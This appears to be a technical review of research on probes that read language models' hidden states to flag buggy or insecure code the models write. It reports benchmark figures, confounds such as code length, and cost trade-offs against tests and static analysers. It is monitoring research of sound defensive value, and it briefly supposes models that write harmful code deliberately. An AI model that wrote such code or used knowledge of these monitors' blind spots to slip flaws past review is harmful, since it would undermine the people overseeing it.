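An overseer usually has to judge one program without three alternatives to compare it with. Klassert tested this case with newer models. Each model wrote ten answers per problem for 1,055 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench and for the BigCodeBench tasks. All the programs came from the model under test, so the probe could not use authorship to tell correct programs from buggy ones. Klassert also kept all the answers to a problem in the same data split. The probe was a set of decision trees that took one hidden state from the final layer as input.

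The table shows the AUROC at three positions on LiveCodeBench and at the end of the code on BigCodeBench. The failure rates leave out answers that contained no program.

| Model | Failure rate, LiveCodeBench | First token of the answer | First token of the code | Last token of the code | Last token of the code, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 42% | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.903 | 0.684 |
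| GPT-OSS-20B | 19% | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.637 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 13% | 0.798 | 0.829 | 0.891 | 0.638 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 43% | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.731 |

The AUROC of 0.903 for Qwen3-Coder is close to a useful level. With 42% of programs failing, a detector with normally distributed scores needs an AUROC of about 0.91 to catch 60% of failures at 90% precision. No model comes near that level on BigCodeBench. The benchmark's tasks use more than 100 Python libraries, and its short prompts leave some requirements unstated, so a program can fail over a detail that the model had no reason to treat as important.

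Klassert added the usage examples from the benchmark's longer prompts. All four models then solved more tasks, but the best AUROC rose for two (for example, from 0.653 to 0.725 for GPT-OSS-20B) and fell for the other two.

Klassert's highest F1, 0.96, is only slightly above the score of about 0.93 that labelling every program correct would get. Both figures are for Nemotron, which solved about 87% of the LiveCodeBench problems for which it produced a program.

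The probe's probabilities were also informative on LiveCodeBench but not on BigCodeBench. Klassert measured them with the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − B / B₀

B is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for faulty), and B₀ is the same quantity when the prediction is always the overall success rate. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than that baseline. At the last token of the code, the probes scored 0.33 to 0.46 on LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, they scored only 0.04 to 0.11 at the best single position for each model.

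More complicated probes did not help much, so the last token of the code seems to contain most of the available signal. Neither joining the hidden states of two tokens nor reading every token of the code with a small recurrent network gave a consistent gain. On LiveCodeBench, the recurrent network did worse than the single-token probe for all four models, and for Nemotron the AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.785. A network that read only the tokens the model was more certain about did better than one that read only the less certain tokens, at 0.896 against 0.877, although Klassert had expected the least certain tokens to be the most informative.

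An earlier probe, OPENIA, used older and mostly smaller models. In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the last hidden state of five code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. On tasks held out from the same benchmark, the probe was right 73–79% of the time. Classifiers built on small pretrained code models and given only the finished code were right 64–75% of the time. About five in six of the faulty CodeLlama programs in the error analysis ran but gave a wrong answer. The probe detected these about as well as programs that crashed, so it does not depend on mistakes that running the program would reveal.

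Bui and colleagues also report large gains over asking the same model to judge the code, but that baseline was too weak. On HumanEval, the published accuracy and precision for three of the five models match those of a judge that gives every program the same answer, so beating that baseline shows little about what hidden states add.

### Forecast or recognition

When forecasting from the prompt, Di Cicco's probe relies on more than the prompt's length. It reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for length alone. Three more flexible models that used only length did no better, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states.

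The most likely explanation is that it detects how hard the problem is for the model. Knowing the difficulty alone can produce an AUROC this high. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard problems, and a model solves 90, 50 and 10 of them. A probe that knows only the difficulty level then has 150 successes to compare with 150 failures:

success on an easier problem than the failure: (90 × 140 + 50 × 90) / 150² = 0.76

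both on the same level: (90 × 10 + 50 × 50 + 10 × 90) / 150² ≈ 0.19

AUROC = 0.76 + 0.19 / 2 ≈ 0.86

The numbers are invented, but LiveCodeBench does contain roughly equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems. Di Cicco's experiment also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so a probe could have done well partly by predicting which problems need long answers.

This explanation also applies to probes that read finished code. Klassert's probe for Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of 0.863 at the first token of the answer, and reading the whole program added only 0.04. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC rose from 0.780 to 0.860 before the code began, then by 0.001 during the code. These differences don't measure recognition exactly, because a probe at the end of the program could rely more on the code and less on the difficulty yet reach a similar AUROC. But they show that an AUROC of 0.90 on a mixture of problems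 is weak evidence that the probe recognises bugs.

Comparing correct and faulty attempts at the same problem would show whether a probe's score depends on the code or only on the prompt. The attempts share a prompt, so a prediction made at the end of the prompt gives them all the same score, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Any higher AUROC must come from what the model wrote. Klassert's ten answers per problem would allow this comparison, but the thesis does not report it. The closest evidence is Ribeiro and Devanbu's ranking of ten attempts by the same model. Qwen's result on HumanEval suggests that some recognition exists, but the other results show that it is often too weak to help.

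A forecast is still useful for allocating effort. A system could send tasks with a low predicted chance of success to a stronger model, or ask for more tests before starting. In Di Cicco's experiment, the model failed 266 tasks on its first attempt and solved only 20 of them in up to four more attempts, even though it saw the error messages. A forecast of failure for this small model would be a good reason to switch models instead of retrying. But a forecast cannot show which attempt to merge, or whether a revised program is better than the original.

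### Losses on other tasks

A probe becomes much less useful if a team has to retrain it for every kind of task. Klassert trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other:

| Model | Trained and tested on BigCodeBench | Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | Trained and tested on LiveCodeBench | Trained on BigCodeBench, tested on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.684 | 0.648 | 0.903 | 0.824 |
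| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.653 | 0.597 | 0.861 | 0.734 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.891 | 0.777 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.731 | 0.615 | 0.854 | 0.741 |

These figures are slightly optimistic because each is the best result from several token positions on the test problems. The losses range from 0.04 to 0.13. A probe trained on library tasks still does fairly well on puzzles, but we would expect the same from a probe that had learned to detect difficulty.

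Smaller differences between training and test data hurt performance less. When Klassert excluded all BigCodeBench tasks in one area, such as cryptography or networking, from training and tested on those tasks, the average change in AUROC across seven areas ranged from −0.020 to +0.022, depending on the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues found larger losses in their test with four candidates. Averaged over all settings, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 52% with training pairs from the same benchmark, 35% with pairs from a set of beginner problems, and 22% with synthetic pairs, which is no better than guessing. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 50%, 43% and 42%. The source of the training pairs accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench, but only 18% on HumanEval. If part of the accuracy on BigCodeBench comes from recognising reference solutions, losing that clue may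 explain some of the drop.

OPENIA also lost accuracy on a new benchmark. Bui and colleagues trained it on one set of short Python problems and tested it on HumanEval, where its accuracy was 56–69%. For two of the five models, always answering "correct" would have done better. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B solved 79% of the problems, but its probe was right 65% of the time. Magicoder solved 73%, and its probe was right 56% of the time.

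A team will therefore probably need to collect training data from its own tasks. A probe trained on public puzzles may still rank the team's programs better than chance, but its published accuracy will not apply to them.

### Finding the faulty line

Flagging a suspicious line would help a developer more than flagging a whole program. To train a probe to do this, Klassert used the line labels described earlier, which mark the lines that a repair changed. A second model tried up to four times to repair each failing LiveCodeBench program with as few edits as possible, and Klassert accepted the first version that passed the tests. In a manual check of 100 labelled programs, the labels matched the bug's location in nearly 90%.

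The probe gives every token a probability of being faulty, and a line gets the highest probability of any of its tokens:

score(line) = max p(token), over all tokens in the line

When correct and faulty programs were mixed, the AUROC for identifying faulty lines was 0.73 to 0.76. That is too low for marking individual lines, because so few are faulty. Among programs that were either correct or had at most three faulty lines, only 1.2% of Qwen3-Coder's lines and 0.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's were faulty, and the F1 never reached 0.1.

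The results were more useful when Klassert used only programs known to be wrong and ranked the lines within each. For Qwen3-Coder, the top three lines included at least one faulty line in 81% of programs.

| Lines the developer reads | Qwen3-Coder, probe | Qwen3-Coder, random order | GPT-OSS-20B, probe | GPT-OSS-20B, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 49% | 19% |
| 2 | 72% | 51% | 61% | 31% |
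| 3 | 81% | 59% | 71% | 38% |

Random order does so well for Qwen3-Coder because the repairs changed a large part of many programs, so 42% of all lines counted as faulty. For GPT-OSS-20B only 17% did, which makes its 71% better evidence that the probe can locate a bug. But that result comes from only about 80 test programs, so the true rate could be roughly 10 points higher or lower.

Both results also leave out many of the harder bugs. The repair model found no working fix for about half of Qwen3-Coder's failing programs and more than half of GPT-OSS-20B's, so Klassert could not label the lines of those programs.

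The line ranking is meaningful only if the program is wrong. If the first probe wrongly flags a sound program, the second will still produce three suspicious lines, and the developer will look for a fault that isn't there. Line rankings are therefore most useful after a failing test has shown that something is wrong, when they can suggest where to start reading.

In *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (2025), Huang and three colleagues read only the hidden state at the end of each line, in an early layer, according to Klassert's account. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on programs in which they had swapped or deleted lines, and then trained a classifier on labelled examples. Their best top-three rate was 64% on a set of code-editing tasks. That rate depends heavily on how many lines count as faulty, so it does not show that Klassert's method is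 better. Their classifier also found errors in Java after training only on Python, which is encouraging for projects that use several languages.

### From puzzles to repositories

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with up to 32 billion parameters writing short Python programs for clearly stated tasks. An AI agent that edits a repository works with several files, existing conventions and unwritten requirements. BigCodeBench is closer to this situation than LiveCodeBench, and the probes did much worse on it.

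Bui and colleagues also tested OPENIA on DevEval, a benchmark in which the model has to write a missing function in an existing project. OPENIA's accuracy was 75–86%, higher than on standalone problems, but 75–88% of the functions were faulty, depending on the model, so answering "incorrect" every time would have done about as well. OPENIA beat that baseline by a few percentage points at most. Completing one function is also much simpler than an agent's work, which includes deciding what to change.

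Agents raise two further problems. The first is deciding which token the probe should read. The last token of the code worked best on puzzles, but an agent may edit ten places in five files, and the end of one edit may come long before the change is complete. Klassert tested how much the position matters by training and testing probes on randomly chosen tokens, from the start of the code to the end of the answer. The AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.82 on LiveCodeBench and was only 0.53 to 0.61 on BigCodeBench. Klassert considers this encouraging for monitoring agents, but the BigCodeBench figures are close to chance.

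The other problem is that an agent runs tests and reads their output while it works. Once a failing test appears in the context, later hidden states can reflect the failure message as well as the code. A probe trained on those states might learn to repeat the test result, which the overseer already has. To find out whether the probe adds anything, researchers would have to look at changes that passed every test the agent ran, and check them against tests the agent never saw. They would also need several attempts at each issue, so that the probe could not succeed merely by identifying hard issues.

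Until a team has run such a test on its own agents, it should use a probe for functional bugs at most to prioritize changes for review, not to approve or block them.

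## Training a probe to detect insecure code

Vulnerabilities are harder to label than functional bugs, because insecure code usually passes functional tests. Researchers have to rely on a working attack, a later security fix or a static analyser's output, each of which takes more work than running a test suite or gives less certain labels.

The flaw is also often a missing check. A probe can only read hidden states for code that exists, so it has to infer the omission from the rest of the function, for example from a file name passed straight from the user to the command that opens the file. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) compared 1,000 C and C++ functions with their versions after a security fix. The fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, which suggests that most fixes add code. This makes the pairs useful for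 training, but a probe could also learn the easy shortcut of judging functions by their length.

### Real vulnerabilities of unfamiliar types

Wiryadi tested whether a probe can recognise types of weakness missing from its training data. The training data were pairs of Python functions from SVEN, each with the code before and after a fix for path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting or SQL injection. For each of five open reviewer models, Wiryadi tried different layers, penalties and ways of combining the tokens, and kept the setting with the best AUROC in cross-validation. Each repository's code stayed in a single fold.

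For four of the five models, the best setting took the maximum of each hidden-state dimension across all tokens. For the fifth, it took a similar maximum over a sliding window of 16 tokens. Averaging over the whole function did worse, perhaps because a flaw that affects only a few tokens barely changes a long average.

The test set came from PatchEval, a collection of disclosed vulnerabilities. Wiryadi selected 234 Python vulnerabilities whose CWE labels did not overlap with the four training types. Developers had fixed 147 of these by changing a single function, so the vulnerable and fixed versions can be compared directly. The table shows how often each method scored the vulnerable version higher. The prompting column gives each model's best result from three prompts, where the score is the probability of "yes" against "no".

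| Reviewer model | Probe, types seen in training (169 vulnerabilities) | Probe, unseen types (147) | Best prompting, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9% | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8% | 66.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5% | 60.8% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 67.1% | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 63.4% | 56.2% |

Every probe did slightly better than chance on unseen types. With only 147 pairs, the true rate for the 7B Qwen model could be from 53% to 69%. The probes' lead over the best prompting was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder, which, when prompted, sometimes gave no verdict and ranked pairs worse than chance. The probes had a clearer advantage over simpler prompts, doing significantly better than a plain question for three models, and better than a question with worked examples for four.

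Step-by-step reasoning made the models' written verdicts only slightly more useful. It reduced the share of pairs in which both versions got the same verdict from 90–97% to 72–86%. The models judged both versions correctly in only 1–13% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt.

Larger models have the same weakness. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked 68 models whether each version in their C and C++ pairs was vulnerable. GPT-5.2 called both versions vulnerable in 82% of pairs and was right about both in 11%. Claude Opus 4.8 called both vulnerable in 53% and neither vulnerable in 27%. Newer models have since replaced these two. For 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts agreed more often than they would have if the model had judged each version independently. The verdict apparently depends mostly on the code that the two versions share.

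### Good at ranking pairs, poor at judging single functions

Melo and colleagues found a much stronger signal in C code, but only when they compared two versions of the same function. They studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters and three datasets, the largest with 4,101 pairs. For each layer, they computed the mean difference between vulnerable and fixed functions, then checked whether the vulnerable version in each held-out pair lay further along this direction. It did in 87–88% of pairs in most layers. Averages for groups of models were 83–86%.

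A classifier trained to judge functions one at a time peaked at an AUROC of about 0.65. A small neural network, which is slightly more flexible than a linear probe, did no better.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a probe gives these scores to eight pairs, where a higher score means more likely to be vulnerable:

| Pair | Fixed version | Vulnerable version | Ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
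| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | yes |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | yes |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | yes |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | no |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | yes |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.72 | yes |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | yes |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.92 | yes |

The probe ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, so its paired ranking accuracy is 87.5%. To calculate the AUROC, we compare every vulnerable function with every fixed one, which gives 64 comparisons. The vulnerable function scores higher in 41 of them:

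AUROC = 41 / 64 ≈ 0.64

A cutoff of 0.55 catches four of the eight vulnerable functions but also flags three of the eight sound ones. The vulnerability usually raises a function's score by 0.12, while the scores of sound functions range from 0.10 to 0.80. A reviewer who sees only one version of a function therefore cannot tell whether a score of 0.62 is high for that function.

A simple model shows how large these differences between functions must be. Suppose each score is the sum of a baseline for the function, a fixed increase δ if the version is vulnerable, and some noise. If the baseline and the noise are normally distributed with variances B and W, then

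paired ranking accuracy = Φ(δ / √(2W))

AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2(B + W)))

The baseline cancels out within a pair, so B appears only in the second formula. A paired accuracy of 87.5% and an AUROC of 0.65 give

(B + W) / W ≈ (1.15 / 0.385)² ≈ 8.9

On these assumptions, nearly 90% of the variance in the probe's scores comes from differences between functions, not from whether a given version of a function is vulnerable. This fits Melo and colleagues' finding that hidden states reveal the type of weakness much more clearly than whether the code has been fixed.

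With an AUROC of 0.65 on single functions, results from a small sample could easily look like chance, which may explain why Wiryadi's preliminary probes found no signal for C and C++ weaknesses.

### Scoring a change by comparing two versions

Code review often supplies the missing comparison, because a proposed change comes with the code it replaces. Melo and colleagues suggest running the model on both versions and measuring how far the change moves the hidden state towards the vulnerable side. If v points from fixed to vulnerable code,

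change score = ((h_after − h_before) · v) / ‖v‖

A positive score means the change makes the code look riskier. The score no longer depends on the function's baseline, so in the example, a change that takes one function from 0.30 to 0.42 gets the same score as a change that takes another from 0.70 to 0.82.

This doesn't help with new functions, which have no earlier version, and coding agents write many of them. One could compare a new function with another attempt at the same task, but the two might differ in many ways besides security.

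A team would also have to separate harmful changes from ordinary ones, which is harder than ranking the two versions of a known vulnerability. Most changes neither introduce nor fix a vulnerability, and their scores will not all be zero. Suppose, optimistically, that harmless changes have an average score of zero, that harmful ones move the score as far as a security fix does in the other direction, and that both vary as much as the differences within Melo and colleagues' pairs. A paired accuracy of 87.5% would then correspond to an AUROC of

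Φ(1.15 / √2) ≈ 0.79

That is clearly better than 0.65, but a cutoff that flags 0.35% of harmless changes would catch only about 6% of the harmful ones. The estimate is for what the method might achieve if everything works as hoped, and Melo and colleagues did not test it on ordinary changes.

### Whether the probe detects security or patches

The most serious objection to these results, which Melo and colleagues also raise, is that the probe may detect whether code has been patched rather than whether it is secure. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested a closely related explanation, that probes rely on function length. They trained linear probes on the average hidden state of each function, using separate projects for training and testing. Across 67 models, the probes correctly ranked 76–83% of pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. But a rule that always picks the shorter function as vulnerable would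 be right in 87.5% of pairs, because most fixes add code. The two versions are usually similar in length, but even a small difference is a strong clue if the vulnerable version is nearly always shorter.

They then evaluated the same probes on two subsets, one of 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5% and one of 125 pairs in which the fix had removed code. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on how often each word and symbol appeared in the code.

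| Pairs | Median or range for the probes | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 76–83% | 73% |
| Versions within 5% in length | 78% | 64% |
| Fix removed code | 55% | 45% |

The probes scored 78% on pairs of similar length, so they use more than length. They also beat the word-count classifier by 14 points, so they probably use more than vocabulary. But they scored near chance when the fix removed code, which suggests that they mainly detect the kind of code that fixes add. Such code may well be relevant to security, since a bounds check is both a typical addition and a real protection. A probe that detects bounds checks is useful, but it does not detect whether a function needs one.

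This could make the probe score some changes incorrectly. A change that deletes an existing check is the opposite of a typical fix, so the probe should give it a high risk score. But a developer or an agent can also introduce a vulnerability by adding a feature. The new code might include error handling and other code typical of patches, so the probe could rate the change as an improvement. The benchmarks contain no such cases, because they create every vulnerable change by reversing a fix.

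The probes also performed about equally well on models with very different abilities. This might mean that even weak models represent the relevant features, or that the features are so simple that detecting them takes little understanding of security. Repeating the experiment on a network with random weights would help decide between these explanations, but Cichoń and Dmitruk did not do this.

Length may also account for part of Melo and colleagues' 87–88% accuracy at ranking pairs, because they give a length-corrected figure only for judging single functions. In their main dataset the vulnerable versions were longer on average, the opposite of what Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs would suggest. But a few fixes that delete large amounts of code could produce that average even if most fixes lengthen the function. Reporting the ranking accuracy separately for fixes that lengthen the function and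 fixes that shorten it would be a better check.

### Secure and insecure answers to the same prompt

Training on a model's own output avoids the problem with patches, because neither program in a pair is a repair of the other. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) built a dataset this way with Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model answer each Python task ten times, labelled the answers with the static analyser CodeQL, and paired secure with insecure answers to the same prompt. This gave them 4,260 pairs for training probes on five types of weakness.

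The probes were 71–87% accurate, depending on the type. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from the layer that performed best on the validation data for each type. They could also be inflated if answers to the same task were in both the training and validation data, because a model's ten answers to one task tend to be similar.

This is the kind of data an overseer needs, since the same model wrote both the secure and the insecure code. However, CodeQL misses some vulnerabilities, and a probe trained on its labels learns to treat those programs as secure. At worst, the probe is an imprecise copy of CodeQL, which the team could run directly. To show that the probe adds something, researchers would have to test it on vulnerabilities that CodeQL misses but that an attack or a human expert has confirmed.

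Yan and Yao also found that the parts of a model where a probe works best are not the parts that drive the model's choice between secure and insecure code. They compared attention heads, the components within each layer that move information between tokens. How well a probe worked on a head was almost unrelated to how much switching off that head changed the model's preference for the secure answer.

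### Differences between types of weakness

A single probe for all vulnerabilities may hide large differences between types. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* describes a separate probe for each of nine CWE types, trained on only about 50 to 150 examples. On test sets with equal numbers of secure and vulnerable functions, the probes' average accuracy was 69% for the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, 79% for the 7B version and 82% for the 14B version. Asking the same models whether the functions were vulnerable gave 40–51% accuracy.

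Part of this accuracy came from the text before the code. The researchers placed a description of the weakness and four labelled examples before each function, and recorded the hidden state afterwards. Without the examples, accuracy fell to 66%, 68% and 75%. A team that knows which weakness it is looking for can improve a probe by describing that weakness to the reviewer model. But these probes were tested on the same types of weakness they were trained on, and a team would have to run a separate probe for each type it cares about.

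Directions transfer between types of weakness to some extent. When Melo and colleagues trained a direction on one family of weaknesses and tested it on another, it ranked 84% of pairs correctly on average. Transfer was weaker for injection attacks, at 70–75%. Wendlinger and colleagues found that models also represent particular kinds of flaw separately, such as memory errors and improper input validation. So the representations seem to have a component shared across types and a component specific to each type. The shared component may partly be the general difference between older and patched code.

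Yan and Yao found that models encode these types very unevenly. For improper certificate validation, probes on 960 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reached at least 65% accuracy. For path traversal, no single-head probe did, although a probe on a whole layer still worked. A monitor that reads only a few components might therefore work for one weakness and fail for another.

### What the prompt reveals about insecure code

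Sternfeld and colleagues asked whether a probe can predict a vulnerability before the model starts writing. They made small random changes to the prompts of a security benchmark, such as replacing one character, and recorded whether the resulting code still worked and was secure. One such change made the archive function lose its path check. Another garbled a single word in a C++ prompt for a function that lists a folder's contents. The model had originally passed the folder name to the listing program as a separate argument, but with the garbled prompt it pasted the name into a shell command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own.

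The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each altered prompt. They trained one for each combination of model, programming language and weakness if at least 10% of the changes affected the outcome. They then grouped the weaknesses into those where the code fails to check or clean its input and those where it uses an unsafe setting, such as a weak algorithm. The table shows the average AUROC for some weaknesses in each group.

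| Missing input handling | AUROC | Unsafe default | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 0.857 | Weak use of AES encryption | 0.761 |
| Command injection | 0.830 | Unsafe file permissions | 0.728 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | Predictable salt | 0.698 |
| Path traversal | 0.749 | Weak RSA encryption | 0.684 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | Weak DSA signature | 0.584 |
| Average of all nine | 0.753 | Average of all nine | 0.674 |

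Sternfeld and colleagues think the difference depends on when the model makes each choice. An input check adds a statement or a branch, which changes the function's structure, and the model may plan that structure from the start. An unsafe default may differ from a safe one by one word or number, which the model may not choose until it reaches that point in the code.

The exceptions fit this explanation. Using AES safely takes several statements, and unsafe use of AES was the easiest weakness to predict in its group. XPath injection, where an attacker manipulates a query on an XML document, was the hardest input-handling weakness to predict, and to prevent it the programmer only has to change the query and its arguments.

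The evidence is still limited. The researchers drew up the groups by hand, apparently after seeing the results, so the statistical test between them (p = 0.009) is less convincing than it looks. The probes also predicted whether code would be both working and secure, so they may partly have predicted functional failures rather than security flaws. Each probe learned from many variants of nearly the same prompt, so its AUROC does not measure how well the probe would do on a new task.

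If the explanation is right, a probe that reads the hidden states while the model writes should detect unsafe defaults much better than one that reads only the prompt. Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing this but have not done so. Until someone does, a team should not rely on a prompt-only probe to rule out weak algorithms or unsafe settings.

### Probes for complexity and malware

In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict two measures of code complexity: cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a function, and Halstead difficulty, which is based on the operators and operands in the code. The paper also reports an accuracy of 86.9% at identifying types of vulnerability in C and C++ code, but that figure comes from language models the researchers fine-tuned for the task. It is therefore not evidence about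 vulnerability probes, although Wiryadi cites the work as an earlier use of probes for that task.

The researchers used these probes to decide how many layers to remove from a model before fine-tuning it. They found the layer where the probes predicted complexity best and deleted the layers above it. This removed a third of the layers in BERT, an older language model, and 72% of the layers in a small Gemma model, with little loss of accuracy at detecting vulnerabilities.

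For vulnerability probes, the result is mainly a reminder to check how well complexity alone predicts the labels, as with length.

The other study concerns malware, which is harmful on purpose. In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 1,500 malicious and 1,500 harmless Python packages, and identified individual neurons that helped or hindered the models in telling the two apart. Strengthening the helpful neurons and suppressing the hindering ones could raise accuracy. Doing the reverse pushed the models towards classifying every package the same way. The size and consistency of these effects differed greatly between models.

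Because the researchers intervened on the neurons, their results are evidence that the models use the information in their verdicts. But malware often contains something conspicuous, such as code that sends passwords to a stranger's server, while an accidental vulnerability may be a single missing line. Neurons that respond to malware may therefore not respond to accidental vulnerabilities, so the study is more relevant to models that write harmful code deliberately.

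### How far the results are from the required accuracy

None of these probes is accurate enough to post warnings in code review. The table estimates how they would perform at a false positive rate of 0.35%, the limit calculated earlier for a base rate of 5%. It also estimates how many vulnerable items reviewers would find by reading the top-ranked 10%. All the estimates assume normally distributed scores, as before, and those in the last column also assume a base rate of 5%.

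| Method | AUROC | Vulnerable items caught at a 0.35% false positive rate | Found in the top-ranked 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues, single C functions | 0.65 | 1.6% | 22% |
| Wiryadi, single Python functions, types seen in training | 0.77–0.85 | 5–11% | 37–52% |
| Before-and-after scoring, optimistic estimate | 0.79 | 6% | 41% |

Wiryadi's best probe would catch only about one vulnerability in nine at this cutoff, and about 62% of its warnings would be right. If only 1% of changes were vulnerable, which is plausible for code that has already passed review, only 24% of its warnings would be right. For unseen types of weakness, Wiryadi reports only the ranking of pairs, so these rates can't be estimated. Wiryadi sees turning that ranking into a detector with a reliable cutoff as the main remaining step.

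The test sets are also too small to measure such a low rate. Wiryadi's test on familiar types used 152 functions, about half of them sound. Even if a probe had raised no false alarms on the sound functions, we could only conclude that its false positive rate was below about 4%.

The results are more promising for deciding what to review first. A probe that puts 40% of the vulnerable changes in the first tenth of the queue would considerably help security reviewers, who rarely have time to read everything. But the estimate depends on the probe ranking ordinary changes as well as it ranks security fixes, and its failure on fixes that remove code is a reason to doubt that it does.

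A team can check part of this without collecting any vulnerabilities. It can compute before-and-after scores for a few thousand changes it has already merged, nearly all of which should be harmless. The share above a given cutoff is a good estimate of the false positive rate. If the highest-scoring changes are mostly routine refactoring and deleted code, the probe is detecting the kind of edit rather than insecure code, and the team can drop it before the harder task of measuring how many vulnerabilities it catches.

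## Testing whether the probe adds to tests, static analysis and model reviewers

A probe is worth running alongside tests, a static analyser and a model reviewer only if it catches defects that they miss, or catches the same ones sooner or with fewer resources. Measuring the probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to determine this, because a team also needs to know which defects it catches.

### Running every check on the same changes

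Take the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective. The team runs its test suite, a static analyser, a model reviewer and a probe on all of them, and sets the probe's cutoff so that it flags 40 changes. Suppose this gives the following results:

| Check | Changes flagged | Defective changes among them | Defective changes that no other check flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 8 | 8 | 2 |
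| Static analyser | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Model reviewer | 30 | 21 | 8 |
| Probe | 40 | 12 | 3 |

Some flags overlap, so the first three checks together flag 38 changes and find 26 of the 50 defects. The probe finds 12 defects, but the other checks already found nine of them. It adds only three, and the team has to read 29 more changes to find them.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI weighs such alarms for its own code reviewer. Let P be the probability that a comment is correct, S what a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it, and F the further damage from a false alarm. The comment's expected value is

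P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

which is positive only if P is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). If V and F are both 1 and S is 15, P has to exceed 12.5%. The probe's extra flags are right 3 times in 29, or about 10%, so they are not worth reading, although 30% of all its flags are right.

The team could also spend the same time on the model reviewer's less certain findings, which might reveal more than three defects. A fair test therefore keeps the total number of alarms fixed. The team fits two models that predict the probability p that a change is defective, one without the probe's score s and one with it:

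log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁T + b₂A + b₃R

log(p / (1 − p)) = a′ + b₁′T + b₂′A + b₃′R + b₄′s

T, A and R stand for the results of the tests, the analyser and the reviewer. The team fits both models on older changes, flags the 38 newer changes that each model ranks highest, and counts the defects.

A small difference could easily be due to chance. Suppose the model with the probe score finds three defects that the model without it misses, and misses none that the other finds. If the score made no real difference, each of these three defects would have been equally likely to be found by either model, so a result this one-sided would occur 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time. A result of six defects to none would occur about 3% of the time, but at the same rate of gain, reaching six would take 2,000 changes with 100 known defects.

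The labels must not come from any of the checks being compared. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) tested the security judgements of their AutoProbe system on code from six open models. AutoProbe was right 82–91% of the time, compared with 50–69% for OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted without examples, and 75–86% for classifiers that read only the code. But the researchers labelled a program insecure if either of the static analysers Bandit and CodeQL flagged it. Like Yan and Yao's experiment, which also used CodeQL labels, this one cannot show that the probe adds anything to static analysis.

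Probes for functional bugs have the same problem if the labels come from tests the team already runs. Better labels come from hidden tests, working attacks and bugs fixed after the merge. Someone also has to check every change that only the probe flagged, since some may contain defects nobody knew about.

### Tests, analysers and filtered warnings

A failing test usually gives the developer a fault they can reproduce, and most teams run tests anyway. How many defects a test suite catches depends on what developers thought to test. Test suites often miss security flaws because insecure code often passes functional tests, as it did in Sternfeld and colleagues' benchmark. A probe for vulnerabilities could therefore add more to a typical test suite than a probe for functional bugs could.

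Static analysers also take little compute, but they raise many false alarms and miss real defects. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) reports a very small test of what another check can add. A fine-tuned model reviewed five flawed Linux kernel functions on which the analyser Semgrep gave no warning. The model flagged all five with the right type of weakness. Five functions are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate, and the test included no sound functions, so it did not measure false alarms.

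Many teams now have a language model filter the analyser's warnings. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that combinations of static analysis and a language model removed 94–98% of false alarms at Tencent while keeping recall high. But a filter can also discard real defects, a risk that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes for general-purpose coding agents that filter security warnings.

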